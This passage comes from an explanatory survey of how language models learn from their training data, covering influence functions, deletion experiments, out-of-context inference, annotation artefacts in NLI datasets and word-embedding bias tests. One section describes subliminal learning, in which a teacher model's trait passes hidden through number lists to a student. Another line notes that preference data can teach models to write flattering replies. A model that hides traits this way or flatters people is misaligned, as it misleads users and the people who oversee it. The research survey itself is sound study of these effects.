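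H is the Hessian, a matrix that records how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights move in each direction. In directions where the curve is steep, a single sentence can move the weights only a little, because moving them further would raise the loss on the rest of the corpus too much. Suppose a model has two weights, q is (1, 1), and two sentences have the gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both gradients have an inner product of 1 with q. If the curvature is 10 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second, the influences are 0.1/N and 2/N, so the second sentence has twenty times as much influence as the first.

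For f, Dai and colleagues used the margin m, which is the log-probability of the correct sentence in a pair minus that of the incorrect one. The loss on the pair is −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). The gradient of this loss weights each pair by σ(−m), which is 0.5 when the model has no preference (m = 0) and about 0.05 when m = 3. The ranking therefore favours sentences that support the model's weaker preferences.

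The full Hessian of a model with 67 million weights would have more than 10^15 entries, so the researchers used an approximation called EK-FAC. They also divided each score by a measure of the gradient's size to keep unusual sentences from dominating the list. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of neural networks. The scores are therefore best treated as suggestions about which sentences matter, and retraining the model provides the evidence.

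### Retraining without the indirect evidence

For each of the 15 phenomena, Dai and colleagues set aside the sentences the filter caught and deleted the 60,000 most influential of the others (about 2.5% of the corpus). They then trained a new model from the same starting weights, with the remaining sentences in the same order. For comparison, they instead deleted 60,000 random sentences of matching length and similar word frequency. They did this with five sets of starting weights and tested the models on minimal pairs not used in the ranking.

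Deleting the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than deleting the random ones for every phenomenon and every set of starting weights. The extra drop in accuracy ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The table shows average accuracy for six of the phenomena.

| Correct sentence (and incorrect version) | Full corpus | Without random sentences | Without indirect evidence | Extra loss (points) |
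|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dress (dresses) crumples | 92.6% | 93.1% | 89.9% | 3.2 |
| Carl cures those (that) horses | 94.1% | 94.2% | 85.6% | 8.6 |
| Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer (suffers) | 73.6% | 76.5% | 64.2% | 12.3 |
| No man has revealed more than (at least) 5 forks | 74.6% | 72.5% | 40.1% | 32.4 |
| Only (Even) Bill would ever complain | 81.9% | 83.9% | 42.0% | 41.9 |
| It's herself who Karen criticized (who criticized Karen) | 55.4% | 50.7% | 6.3% | 44.4 |

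A score of 6.3% means that the model nearly always prefers the wrong sentence, since a model with no preference would score about 50%. The largest losses mostly occurred where the full model was already weak. Dai and colleagues caution that in such cases the deletion may only have shifted preferences about the wording of the test sentences. The "only" sentences are an exception, since the full model got 82% of them right and the deletion lowered that score by 42 points more than the random deletion did.

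Shared vocabulary does not explain the effect, because deleting the 60,000 sentences whose words best matched the test usually changed accuracy little. The influential sentences mainly helped with specific phenomena rather than with grammar in general. Deleting the sentences chosen for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points relative to the full corpus, but lowered accuracy on each of the others by a median of only 0.3.

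Many of the influential sentences shared part of the construction's structure. One test pair contrasts "themselves" with "itself" as the pronoun referring to "a lot of patients who can sell some couch". One of the influential sentences for this phenomenon was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the same kind of agreement but no relative clause. In the 11 phenomena where the researchers could compare structure, the influential sentences met the filter's structural conditions at 1.3 to 62 times the rate of the random ones, with a median of 4.7.

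This experiment removed the indirect evidence from the corpus and kept the direct evidence, which is close to the reverse of data cleaning. It shows that models use indirect evidence even when they have direct examples, but not how much they would learn from indirect evidence alone. The filtered-corpus studies are a better test of that.

For the five phenomena with enough direct evidence, Dai and colleagues also deleted 60,000 randomly chosen direct sentences. This lowered accuracy less than deleting indirect sentences did. For "more than 5 forks", accuracy fell to 71.3% after the direct deletions and to 40.1% after the indirect ones. But the direct deletions removed only 13% to 87% of the direct evidence, depending on the phenomenon, and were chosen at random, whereas the deleted indirect sentences were the most influential available.

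### Where models fail to infer the pattern

Other experiments have found much weaker learning from indirect evidence. For *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) trained models on text resembling what children hear and read, after removing direct evidence for four phenomena that linguists have long considered hard to learn from examples. With 10 million words, transformers (the type of network behind current language models) scored above chance on all four, but they scored only 52.8% on which noun a word like "herself" refers to and 55.7% on questions such as "Will the man who did read the book leave?" With 50 million words, the score for words like "herself" rose to 65.1%, but the score for questions was still only 53.8%.

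Restoring the direct evidence made no consistent difference. The models scored 54% on questions, so they had learned little with or without it, and the result doesn't show that the indirect evidence was sufficient. The direct evidence was also very sparse, making up about 0.2% of sentences for questions and 0.07% for reflexives such as "herself".

In *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024) added sentences instead of deleting them, inserting up to 100 for each invented word into 16 million words of Wikipedia text. They tested seven grammatical phenomena and counted a sentence as direct evidence only if it was identical to the correct test sentence. If the test sentence is "<wug> has devoted herself", where <wug> is the invented word, then "<wug> is painting herself" is lexically indirect evidence because it has the same structure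 but different words. "<wug> judges her work" is also syntactically indirect because its structure differs. Most of Patil and colleagues' filters would treat the painting sentence as direct evidence and delete it.

The models learned from training sentences identical to the test sentences. When the training sentences had the same structure but different words, the models learned only four of the seven phenomena, and when the structure differed too, they rarely learned anything. In one case, the extra training sentences made the models' performance worse. That test measured whether the models treated an invented verb as taking an object, as in "some trees <wug>ed the car", and the training sentences had the form "every lion hunts what no prey can <wug>". The object of "<wug>" in that sentence is "what", which comes before the verb, and the models apparently learned that nothing should follow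 "<wug>".

This result contradicts the filtered-corpus studies less directly than it seems to. The Wikipedia text contained plenty of direct evidence for the grammatical rules in sentences with ordinary words. The models only had to infer a property of one new word, such as its gender or number, from at most 100 sentences. The invented words were also artificial tags with no recognisable parts. When Oba and colleagues used made-up words that looked like English and took a plural "s", the models scored between 81% and 91% on three of the phenomena without seeing any of the added sentences. The result with the tags is therefore weaker evidence about whether a model can rebuild a deleted rule than about how slowly a small model learns the properties of a rare word.

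In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) found stronger evidence that deletion can work by repeating the filtering with up to 5.6 billion tokens of text. At the two largest sizes, removing the direct evidence lowered accuracy to chance or below for three of four phenomena. Accuracy on words like "anymore", which normally require a negation, fell from 86% to 54%. The exception was sentences such as "There are few cars", and the researchers suspect their filter missed some of these.

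One might have expected the knowledge to survive better with a larger corpus, which should contain more indirect evidence. But Sindlinger and colleagues chose phenomena they expected to depend on specific sentences, and they trained only one model of each kind at each size. Their results show that models of this size cannot infer some patterns, but not how common such patterns are.

### Do influence functions find the right sentences?

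Sindlinger and colleagues ran this experiment mainly to test influence functions. They selected test items that the model got right after training on the full corpus but wrong after the deletion. The deleted sentences must have made the difference for these items, so a good influence function should rank those sentences highly. The researchers compared three versions and examined the ten top-ranked sentences for each item.

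The best version, K-FAC, is closely related to the one Dai and colleagues used. For "There are few cars", up to 86% of its top ten results contained the target construction, compared with only up to 51% for questions and for words like "anymore", and 30% for reflexives. A simple search for matching words scored 100% on reflexives.

Many of the other top-ranked sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could support "The boy hurt himself". Such a sentence may have helped the model, or the method may have ranked it highly by mistake, and we can't tell which from the ranking alone. Dai and colleagues' main result doesn't depend on the answer, because they deleted the sentences and measured the loss, but it is risky to assume that any particular sentence on their list taught the model a rule.

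### From grammar to facts

A model can also learn facts after the sentences that state them are removed from its training data. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. For each fact it got right, they removed every sentence that mentioned both names, and often those that mentioned only one, then trained a new model on the remaining text. Accuracy fell from 20.5% to 17.3%. Of the roughly 660 facts the original model got right, the new model missed 261 and still got about 400 right. Some of these may have been good guesses, since the test offered a fixed list of answers. The new model also got some facts right that the original had missed, probably because the deletion had weakened competing answers.

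*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could combine clues from thousands of separate documents and state the conclusion in words, which is more demanding than guessing from a list. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between known cities and places with names like "City 50337". One exact distance puts a city somewhere on a circle, a second leaves at most two possible points, and a third usually rules out one of those. No single training example could identify the place, and the known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from it. When the researchers asked what City 50337 was, without showing the model any distances, it could answer "Paris". Across five hidden cities, it gave the correct name 56% of the time.

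They designed four other tasks on the same principle.

| Task | Each training example contains | The model must infer | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | A distance or direction to a known city | Which city it is | Correct name 56% of the time |
| Coins | One flip of a named coin | How biased the coin is | Weak, but better than the baseline |
| Functions | One input and output of a named function | The rule, such as x + 14 | Wrote most of the simple rules as code |
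| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs of an unnamed function | Which two functions are in use | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether a sum of hidden 0s and 1s is odd | Each hidden value | 80% probability on the correct value |

The coin task shows how many examples a model may have to combine. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The models' answers often gave the wrong bias, but for 22 of 24 models, the probabilities they gave were enough to identify the coin they had trained on.

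A model might give the right answer for the wrong reason, such as saying "Paris" whenever someone asks about an unknown city. For most of the tests, Treutlein and colleagues therefore required the model to give the answer more often to the correct question than to questions about the other hidden items. They also put up to 200 of the training examples into the prompt of a model without the fine-tuning. This model failed on locations, coins and parity, and did hardly any better with 200 examples than with 10. The fine-tuned model therefore probably linked the code name to Paris during training, rather than recalling the distances and working out the city when asked.

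The ability was unreliable. Results varied between training runs and with the wording of the prompt, and the models struggled with rules that combine multiplication and addition. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both. This suggests newer models would do better still, but the two models may differ in more than size.

The experiment also made the task easier in two ways that a cleaned corpus might not. GPT-3.5 had already learned where Paris was, so it only had to link the city to its code name. The dataset also contained about 5,000 examples for each city and nothing else, whereas clues left after cleaning would be scattered among billions of unrelated sentences.

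*Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) reports mixed results from a related experiment with a newer model. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of three fictional chatbots: Pangolin, which answers in German; Albatross, which gives wrong yes-or-no answers; and Axolotl, which uses words beginning with vowels. The training data contained no examples of the chatbots talking. The researchers then put sample replies into the prompt, as if the model had written them, and asked for its name. GPT-4o became more likely to answer "Pangolin" after German replies, but it did not reliably identify the other two. Replies in Axolotl's style even made it less likely to say "Axolotl". It was better at describing the behaviour, which it could do from the replies in the prompt.

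### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can also pick up a trait from data unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then discarded any output that contained more than numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. In some cases, the student answered "cat" far more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

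This differs from inferring Paris from distances. A person with a map, or any other learner that knew enough geography, could use the distances to find Paris. Nobody could work out from a list of three-digit numbers that its author loves cats. The numbers carry the trait only because a particular network happens to connect them to it. The instruction about cats slightly changes which digits the teacher produces, and training the student to imitate those digits can also shift its weights towards "cat". This kind of transfer requires two outputs to overlap inside the network, but they don't need to be related in meaning.

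Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on the method of fine-tuning. LoRA reduces the computing resources needed by keeping the original weights W₀ fixed and training only a correction, so the new weights are W₀ + (α/r)BA. A and B are small tables of weights, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank r limits how many independent directions it can use. In a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, a preference for cats passed to the student most strongly at rank 8, and preferences for eagles, owls and wolves at rank 64. The effect weakened or vanished at much lower or higher ranks, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

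The effect also depended on the prompt. Qwen normally receives a short opening instruction that tells it its name. When this instruction was present in both training and testing, a student whose teacher favoured wolves mentioned them in 50% of its answers at rank 32, against a baseline of 9%. When the researchers left the instruction out of the test, the figure was 13%. Switching off the correction only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect for cats and eagles.

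These results suggest that subliminal learning is a fragile way for a bias to spread, at least in the open models that Nief and colleagues tested. But Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains the models, so the LoRA explanation may not apply to them.

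## Annotation artefacts in labelled datasets

Labelled datasets often contain patterns that their makers did not intend or notice. An annotation artefact is a spurious correlation that comes from how people or models wrote or labelled the examples. Thousands of training examples may show an artefact directly, so a model can learn it without indirect evidence.

The best-studied cases come from natural language inference (NLI), where each example is a pair of sentences, a premise followed by a hypothesis. The label indicates whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). In principle, choosing the right label requires reading both sentences.

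### How crowd workers wrote the hypotheses

The SNLI dataset of 2015 contains about 570,000 labelled sentence pairs. Its makers took the premises from Flickr photo captions. They showed each caption to a paid online worker and asked for three new sentences, one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. Because the worker knew the label before writing each sentence, the label could influence the wording.

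*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) suggests that workers took shortcuts to write quickly. Workers were given a premise and wrote one sentence that was true, one that might be true and one that was false. One premise was "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock". For the true sentence, the worker dropped most of the detail and wrote "There are at least three people on a loading dock". For the sentence that might be true, the worker added a purpose and wrote "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family". For the false sentence, the worker used "not" to say that the woman was not taking money for her sticks.

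The instructions may have encouraged these habits. They gave a sample premise about two dogs running through a field, with the sample answers "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". "Animal" and "outdoors" turned out to be two of the words most closely tied to entailment.

To find such words, Gururangan and colleagues computed the PMI between each word and each label, after adding 100 to every count so that rare words would not top the list. If a word occurs only once, in a contradiction, this lowers its PMI with that label from 1.58 to about 0.01. The table lists some of the words they found in SNLI and in MultiNLI, a later dataset made in the same way from fiction, letters, telephone speech and other sources.

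| Label | Typical words | Probable shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | outdoors, animal, instrument, some, various | Replace a specific word or number with a vaguer one |
| Neutral | tall, sad, first, favourite, because | Add a detail or a reason |
| Contradiction | nobody, no, never, sleeping, cat | Deny the scene, or replace what is in it |

"Sleeping" contradicts almost any activity in a photograph. "Cat" probably owes its place to the many photographs of dogs.

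"Nobody" is the most extreme case, with only 13 exceptions in the count by Serrano and colleagues. But the 2,368 contradictions that contain it are only 1.3% of the 183,187 in the training set, according to label counts in a programming notebook by Potts. A model that learned only this rule would gain little. Negation in general is more common but is a less reliable sign of contradiction. According to *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019), 58.4% of SNLI pairs with a negation are contradictions, compared with 33.3% by chance.

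Sentence length also correlates with the label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has 9 tokens, whereas 60% of entailed hypotheses have 7 or fewer, probably because workers often made a true sentence by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, every word also appears in the premise, compared with 0.2% of hypotheses with the other two labels.

These artefacts do not make any single example wrong. For example, "A woman is not taking money" does contradict the premise about selling sticks. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) point out in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* that a person inspecting examples one by one cannot see an artefact, because it exists only across the dataset.

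### Guessing the label without the premise

Gururangan and colleagues measured how well all these cues together predict the label. They trained fastText, a simple classifier based on single words and pairs of adjacent words, on the hypotheses alone. If the hypotheses contained no cues, it could do no better than always choosing the most common label, which scores 34.3% on SNLI and about 35% on MultiNLI. The classifier scored 67.0% on SNLI. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9% on text from the same sources as the training data and 52.3% on text from other sources.

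A classifier that guesses at random among three labels is right a third of the time, so it would score 67% if it knew the labels for half of the examples and guessed the rest. A score of 67% therefore does not mean that artefacts give away two thirds of the labels. By the same calculation, the MultiNLI score corresponds to knowing about three labels in ten.

*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar test on ten datasets, using a neural network that read only the hypothesis. On six of them, the network was more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

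| Dataset | Origin of the pairs | Always the commonest label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote the hypotheses | 34.3% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI | Workers wrote the hypotheses | 35.5% | 55.5% |
| SPR | Converted from another task | 65.4% | 86.6% |
| SciTail | People labelled ready-made pairs | 60.0% | 66.6% |
| JOCI | People labelled ready-made pairs | 57.3% | 62.6% |
| FN+ | Converted from another task | 57.5% | 61.1% |

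The largest gain was on SNLI, but the network also beat the most common label on four datasets whose hypotheses were not written by workers. For one of these, FN+, software had replaced words in existing sentences, producing hypotheses such as "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues checked samples of the network's correct answers by hand. Of the hypotheses it correctly labelled as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly labelled as not entailed, so bad grammar seems to have revealed the label. On the remaining four datasets, the network did no better than the most common label.

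In SPR, the network may have used general knowledge, which is a more legitimate cue than word choice. The dataset's hypotheses include "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", which anyone who knows what experts and campaigns are can label without a premise. Poliak and colleagues distinguish this from word-choice artefacts because it reflects regularities of the real world.

Negation is a harder case, because denying something is a natural way to contradict it. A Stanford course handout still counts it as an artefact, because someone could build a dataset in which negation was associated with the other labels and people would label it without confusion. By this test, a pattern can have a good linguistic explanation and still be an artefact if a model that depended on it would fail on other clear examples.

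### Do full models use the cues?

These results describe the data. A classifier given only the hypothesis has to use whatever the hypothesis reveals, but a model given both sentences might use the premise instead. Researchers have to test the full model to find out whether it does.

Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into "easy" examples, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" examples, which it had not. They then tested three of the best NLI models of the time, all trained on both the premise and the hypothesis.

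| Model | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI, easy | MultiNLI, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 92.4% | 69.4% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 92.6% | 71.3% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 93.4% | 72.7% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

They concluded that the models relied heavily on artefacts, but the large drop supports a weaker conclusion. A model that used exactly the same cues as fastText would score zero on the hard examples, because fastText got all of them wrong. The models scored 56% to 73%, which shows that they also learned a good deal from the premise. Some examples may also be hard for other reasons. If a worker mislabelled a "nobody" sentence as "entailment", fastText would probably miss it and the example would end up in the hard set, where even a perfect reader would be marked wrong.

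Pretrained models narrowed the gap. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) tested several models on Gururangan and colleagues' hard SNLI examples. InferSent, which has no such pretraining, scored 69.3%, BERT 80.3% and RoBERTa 82.7%. RoBERTa scored 91.7% on the whole test set. Liu and colleagues also built a harder set from examples in which every telltale phrase points to the wrong label. RoBERTa scored 75.8% on this set, compared with 98.9% on examples in which every such phrase points to the right label.

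Serrano and colleagues tested whether models learn correlations between individual words and labels. For each label, they took the 50 words most strongly associated with it in the training data. Among test examples containing each word, they compared a model's accuracy on those with the associated label and those with a different label. If the model had not learned the correlation, its accuracy should be similar on both groups. They then calculated how likely a difference as large as the observed one would be if the errors were randomly shuffled among the examples. For versions of RoBERTa-large fine-tuned on SNLI, this probability was at most 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷. The results were similarly clear on pairs of duplicate questions, but mixed on a third dataset, in which words and labels were less closely linked. Mislabelled or unusually difficult examples could also contribute to the difference in accuracy.

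### The word-overlap shortcut

Researchers can avoid that problem by writing new examples in which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MultiNLI assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise. They also looked at two narrower versions, one that applies only when the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise, and another that applies only when that run is also a complete grammatical unit. The table shows how often each shortcut gives the right and the wrong answer in the MultiNLI training set. Each row's counts include those of the rows below it.

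| Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow | Shortcut right | Shortcut wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 | 261 |
| The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
| If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

The broadest shortcut is right for 89% of the pairs to which it applies. The 261 exceptions are only weak evidence against it. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that is missing from the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could keep the shortcut and handle these pairs with a second one about negation.

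McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS from 30 sentence templates, with 1,000 examples of each. The shortcut gives the right answer in half of the examples and the wrong one in the rest. The researchers trained four models on MultiNLI, including BERT, which scored 84% on ordinary MultiNLI examples. On HANS, all four almost always answered "entailment". Where that was wrong, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for random guessing. BERT failed on every such example that swapped the subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". It did better on some other templates, reaching 39% on pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor".

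The test was also fairly difficult for people. Online workers scored 76% and three linguists 97%. But the workers did equally well whether or not the premise entailed the hypothesis, so they were not using the shortcut.

Earlier tests had found that BERT handles grammatical agreement well, so its failure does not seem to come from an inability to tell subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues also retrained the models after adding 30,000 examples built like those in HANS, equal to about 8% of the training set. Most of the models then did very well on HANS. The original training data had apparently not shown them that word order matters for this task.

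When the researchers left some templates out of the added examples, BERT transferred what it had learned to only some of them. In one run, none of the added passive premises entailed the hypothesis, and BERT then got 0% on passive premises that did. It had probably learned another shortcut, that a passive premise means "not entailed".

Pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise make up only 0.6% of the MultiNLI training set, yet the models applied the shortcut of predicting entailment to almost every such pair in HANS. The models may also have learned this shortcut indirectly from the many pairs with partial overlap, but McCoy and colleagues did not test this.

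### Evidence that models read the premise

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) argue in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* that researchers had been too quick to dismiss models trained on datasets with artefacts. They compare such a model to a person who studies for a task using examples that make cheating possible. The person has to cheat if they can see only half of each example, but may still learn to do the task properly if they can see all of it.

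To test this, they took SNLI examples that simple classifiers, including one that saw only the hypothesis, had labelled correctly. They kept each hypothesis but rewrote the premise by hand so that the correct label changed. In one example, the hypothesis has a little girl riding her ox in a desert. The original premise puts her in a lush green field, and the new one has the ox carrying her through the Sahara, so the label changes from contradiction to entailment. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would keep giving the old label.

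RoBERTa, trained on ordinary SNLI examples, correctly labelled 76% to 90% of the rewritten examples for five of the six possible label changes, and about 75% of 300 examples from a related task. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude, on good evidence, that the model does use the premise. But for the change from neutral to entailment, its accuracy was only 42%. A neutral hypothesis usually contains an added detail, and the model may often have treated such a detail as a sign of "neutral" even when the new premise confirmed it. With only 50 examples of each change, the 42% could be off by more than ten points in either direction. The model's average accuracy over all six changes was 73%, compared with 91% on unaltered SNLI examples.

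Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, used a test that needs no rewriting, replacing the premise with one picked at random from another example. The new premise is almost always unrelated to the hypothesis, so the right answer becomes "neutral". They measured how often the model changed its answer in cases where it had first answered "entailment" or "contradiction".

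The results depended mainly on the dataset. When the premise was swapped for an unrelated sentence, models fine-tuned on RTE, a small NLI dataset, changed their answer about the hypothesis in 97% to 100% of cases. Twelve models fine-tuned on MultiNLI did so in 47% to 82% of cases.

The strength of the cues in a dataset did not predict well whether models trained on it would ignore part of the input. Models that saw only part of the input did better than always guessing the most common answer, by 20 to 30 points on MultiNLI and by 32 to 71 points on three reading-comprehension datasets. Yet models trained on the reading-comprehension data changed their answer over 95% of the time when the passage was swapped. Where the cues were weak, though, models nearly always used the whole input.

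Prompting can produce the same effect as fine-tuning. With no examples in its prompt, a version of GPT-3 changed its answer on 93% of the swapped MultiNLI pairs. This fell to 66% with three examples and 62% with nine, although its accuracy on the ordinary test rose. Elazar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have been trained on MultiNLI and memorised labels. That would not explain why it did so much better on the swapped pairs without examples, unless the examples helped it recognise the dataset.

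The two studies do not contradict each other, since Srikanth and Rudinger used SNLI and Elazar and colleagues did not. Elazar and colleagues left SNLI out because many of its captions describe similar scenes, so "neutral" was correct for only 70% of the swapped pairs they checked. Their test also cannot show that a model uses the premise properly. A model that relies on word overlap would pass it, because a random premise shares few words with the hypothesis, but would fail on HANS.

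Most models use both the premise and the hypothesis but still give the artefacts some weight. A model may ignore the premise if an artefact is reliable enough. Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, made a toy dataset of short strings in which the answer was "true" if the premise and the hypothesis began with the same letter. In the training data they also added the letter c to the hypothesis whenever the answer was "true". The network learned to rely only on the c and scored 50% on test strings without it, no better than chance. Few cues in real datasets are that reliable, so a model can still lower its loss by using the premise.

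### Artefacts that a partial-input test misses

A dataset can pass the hypothesis-only test and still contain artefacts. The overlap shortcut is one example, since a classifier has to see both sentences to detect it. Feng and colleagues constructed a more extreme case by putting one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis. Neither word alone predicts the label, but the two together determine it. A classifier that reads only one of the sentences therefore scores at chance, while one that reads both can get every answer right without understanding either sentence.

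They found something similar in SNLI itself. A BERT classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. When they also gave it the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%, solving 15% of the examples it had previously missed. In one of these, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the extra word was "camera". A person could not work out the label from that, but in several similar training examples a child smiles at a camera, and a hypothesis that says the child is crying contradicts the premise.

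A low hypothesis-only score is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is clean, because it rules out only one kind of cue for one kind of classifier. The same is true of checks on cleaned data, which may find no trace of the old artefact because they don't test the right combination of features.

### Hypotheses written by language models

Developers now often have language models write training examples, because this is faster and cheaper than paying people. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) tested whether this also removes the artefacts. They gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the instructions the SNLI workers had received, along with a third of the SNLI training premises. They then trained BERT classifiers on the hypotheses alone. The table shows each classifier's accuracy on hypotheses from each source. Random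 guessing would score about 33%.

| Trained on hypotheses by | Tested on SNLI workers | Tested on Llama 2 | Tested on Mistral | Tested on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI workers | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama 2 | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

Classifiers that saw only the hypothesis predicted the label correctly more often for hypotheses written by models than for those written by workers. The cues they learned also worked on other writers' hypotheses. One trained only on Llama 2's hypotheses labelled 81% of GPT-4's correctly. The classifier trained on the workers' hypotheses did better on GPT-4's than on the workers' own, which suggests that GPT-4 used many of the same shortcuts and used them more consistently.

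GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 of its contradictions, over a fifth of the total. Mistral used "sitting on a bench" about as often. In a longer version of the study, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), Proebsting and Poliak trained an even simpler classifier that could see only ten chosen words. It scored over 60% on the hypotheses from each of the three models, but on the workers' hypotheses it did barely better than always guessing the most common label. Part of the difference is probably because a single language model writes every example in its dataset, whereas SNLI had many workers with different habits.

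The models may have learned these habits from SNLI, if it was in their training data. A model's hypothesis and the worker's hypothesis for the same premise and label shared only about a fifth of their words, so the models did not simply copy the dataset. The other likely source is the prompt. Several of the strongest giveaway words, such as "There" for entailment and "Someone" for Llama 2's neutral sentences, also appear in the instructions' sample answers. These samples seem to have influenced the human workers too.

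The models were from 2023 and the researchers did not filter the output, so the figures may overstate the problem in carefully made datasets. Artefacts also do not always carry over from one dataset to another. Belinkov and colleagues found that a hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI did worse than always guessing the most common label on most other NLI datasets, whose makers had collected the sentences in different ways. It beat that baseline by about ten points on MultiNLI, for which workers had followed a procedure similar to SNLI's.

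Human preference data could pick up artefacts in the same way. To create this data, people choose the better of two chatbot replies, and developers use the choices in training. If people tend to choose longer or more flattering replies, a model can learn to write longer or more flattering replies whether or not its answers improve.

### Position cues in tests of AI agents

Newer kinds of dataset have artefacts too. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, such as searching for a flight and then booking it. When an agent fails, developers want to know which step went wrong. Several benchmarks test whether a model acting as a judge can find that step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) compares the labels in five such benchmarks with guesses based only on a step's position.

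In one of them, τ-bench, replaying the runs confirmed a decisive wrong step for only 11.1% of the failures. The other labels follow a convention and usually mark the point where the agent gave up, which tends to be the last step. A rule based only on position could match up to 88% of the labels on 34 failed airline bookings by a small Llama model, and up to 67% for a larger Llama model. Among the failures with a confirmed decisive step, the labelled steps were closer to the middle of the run, and position was almost useless for predicting them.

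A judge may score well on such a benchmark because it finds the errors or because it favours late steps. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes a way to tell which. The researchers alter the record of a run so that one cue moves while the error stays in place. If the judge then picks a different step, the cue must have caused the change.

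## Stereotypes in word associations

Stereotypes occur throughout ordinary text, whereas annotation artefacts are specific to particular datasets. A model learns stereotypes along with the meanings of words. Researchers use the term "semantic bias" for a stereotyped association between a social group and an attribute.

Researchers first measured such biases in word embeddings, which are tables that give each word one vector, which is the same in every sentence. A program learns the vectors by tracking which words occur near each other in a large corpus. Words used in similar contexts therefore end up with similar vectors, as they do inside a language model. Embeddings are easier to study than language models because anyone can compare their vectors directly.

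### The Word Embedding Association Test

The best-known measure is adapted from a psychological test for people, the Implicit Association Test (IAT). Participants sort words as quickly as possible by pressing one of two keys. In one round, they press one key for flowers and pleasant words and the other for insects and unpleasant words. In another round, flowers and insects swap keys. Most people are slower when flowers share a key with unpleasant words, and psychologists use the difference in speed to measure how closely people associate flowers with pleasantness.

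Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, replaced reaction times with the cosine of the angle between two word vectors. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Their Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, takes two equally large sets of target words, X and Y (such as flowers and insects), and two sets of attribute words, A and B (such as pleasant and unpleasant words). The association of a single word w is

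s(w) = [average of cos(w, a) over A] − [average of cos(w, b) over B].

The test statistic is the sum of s(w) over X minus the sum over Y. The effect size is

d = [average of s over X − average of s over Y] / [standard deviation of s over all the words in X and Y].

For example, suppose the only pleasant word is "love", with the vector (1, 0), and the only unpleasant word is "agony", with the vector (0, 1).

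| Word | Vector | Cosine with "love" | Cosine with "agony" | Association s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rose | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| daisy | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
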